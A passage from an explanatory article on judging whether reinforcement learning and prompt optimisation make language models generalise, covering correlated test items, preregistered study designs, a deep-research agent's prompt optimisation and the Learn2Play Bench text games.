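Schulz therefore counts each pair of twins as one observation. If the method had no effect, the probability that all eight pairs would favour the same side would be 2/2⁸, or 0.008. With only five pairs, it would be 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

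Finally, 50 problems from one environment are not 50 independent tests of transfer. If a model happens to have learned a habit that suits that environment, its score may rise on all 50 at once. Suppose a test has n problems, with m from each environment, and that the gains on two problems from the same environment have a correlation of ρ. The test is then worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent problems. Zeng and colleagues' 2,500 held-out problems from 50 environments would be worth about 230 if ρ were 0.2, and only 50 if it were 1. With a single test environment, no number of problems can show how much transfer varies between environments. Estimates of uncertainty should therefore resample whole environments, as well as training runs where there are several.

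### Two careful designs

Sagtani and Garg studied what reinforcement learning adds after a model has learned to imitate correct answers, using tasks that involve diagnosing faulty AI training jobs. In a pilot, imitating 1,200 answers raised a 3-billion-parameter model's score from 0.311 to 0.785, while 15 steps of GRPO barely changed it. Before the full experiment, they wrote down which comparisons they would make, how they would test them and how they would describe the results. For example, they would call a statistically clear gain of less than about a point "modest but measurable", and reserve strong language for gains of at least five points. They also left one set of tasks untouched until the final test.

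After imitation, 60 steps of GRPO added 0.22 points on tasks from the familiar distribution, with a 95 percent interval from −0.06 to 0.51. On the untouched tasks, which had new wording and new variants of the faults, it added 0.33 points, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.68. Imitation and GRPO together added 51.8 points over the original model on the untouched tasks, but 51.5 of those came from imitation, so the apparent gain depends heavily on which model is the baseline.

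The gain of 0.33 points is less secure than its interval implies. The interval covers variation between tasks but not between training runs, and there was only one run. The 168 tasks in that comparison come from only 12 types. With two main tests at the 5 percent level, there was up to a 10 percent chance that at least one would succeed by luck. The untouched tasks came from the same generator as the training tasks, so they are a mild test of transfer. The training tasks were static, so the study can't show whether a dynamic environment would have added more. But its design would suit that comparison, and the computing for the whole study cost only $8.69.

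In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) optimised the prompts of an agent that searches for sources and writes reports with citations. They left its weights alone, so their results don't measure the effect of reinforcement learning. To guard against overlap between training and test topics, they grouped questions by source article and put each group in only one of the training, validation and test sets. The best prompts raised the score by 0.202 on 24 validation questions but by only 0.079 on 500 test questions, with an interval from 0.051 to 0.107. Two more optimisation runs gave test gains of 0.130 and 0.112.

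Nearly half of the winning prompts consisted of memorised training answers. Lumer and colleagues tested the prompts on the exact training questions and found a gain of only 0.090, so the memorised answers had hardly helped. The gap more likely arose because they had chosen the best of seven candidates using 24 questions and a noisy judge. Without this test, they could easily have blamed the gap on memorisation.

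They also replaced the original judges with one from a different company. On 12 test questions, the gain was 0.069 with the original judges and 0.129 with the new one. The sample is small, but it gives no sign that the gain depended on the original judges' preferences. A prompt with the same general rules but no memorised answers recovered about 57 percent of the gain on 100 test questions, although its improvement wasn't statistically clear.

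### Games with unfamiliar rules

A model may do better on new questions only because training has drawn out what it already knew. Learn2Play Bench addresses this with 20 text games that have hidden and often counterintuitive rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, while working hard doesn't. An agent plays each game five or ten times and has to work out the rules from what happens.

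The model's weights never change, so any learning depends on what the agent carries from one attempt to the next. Kimi K3's score rose by 16.9 points between its early and late attempts when it could see the full record of earlier ones, but by only 0.3 when it couldn't.

Li and colleagues also compared games that repeat exactly with versions that change the characters, objects or layout but keep the rules. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.90 points per attempt when the game repeated and by 2.23 when it changed. Claude Opus 5 improved by 4.10 and 3.51, respectively. Logs from one game show why such differences can arise. Opus 5 applied a rule it had learned from earlier bosses to new ones, while Sonnet 5 tested each new boss's preferences from the beginning.

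Researchers could test a model on these games before and after training in a dynamic environment, with no notes carried over from training. If the model had learned from the environment how to learn from feedback, it should improve faster from one attempt to the next than it did before. Recalling familiar rules would help little. Li and colleagues compared finished models, so they didn't test whether any particular kind of training has this effect.
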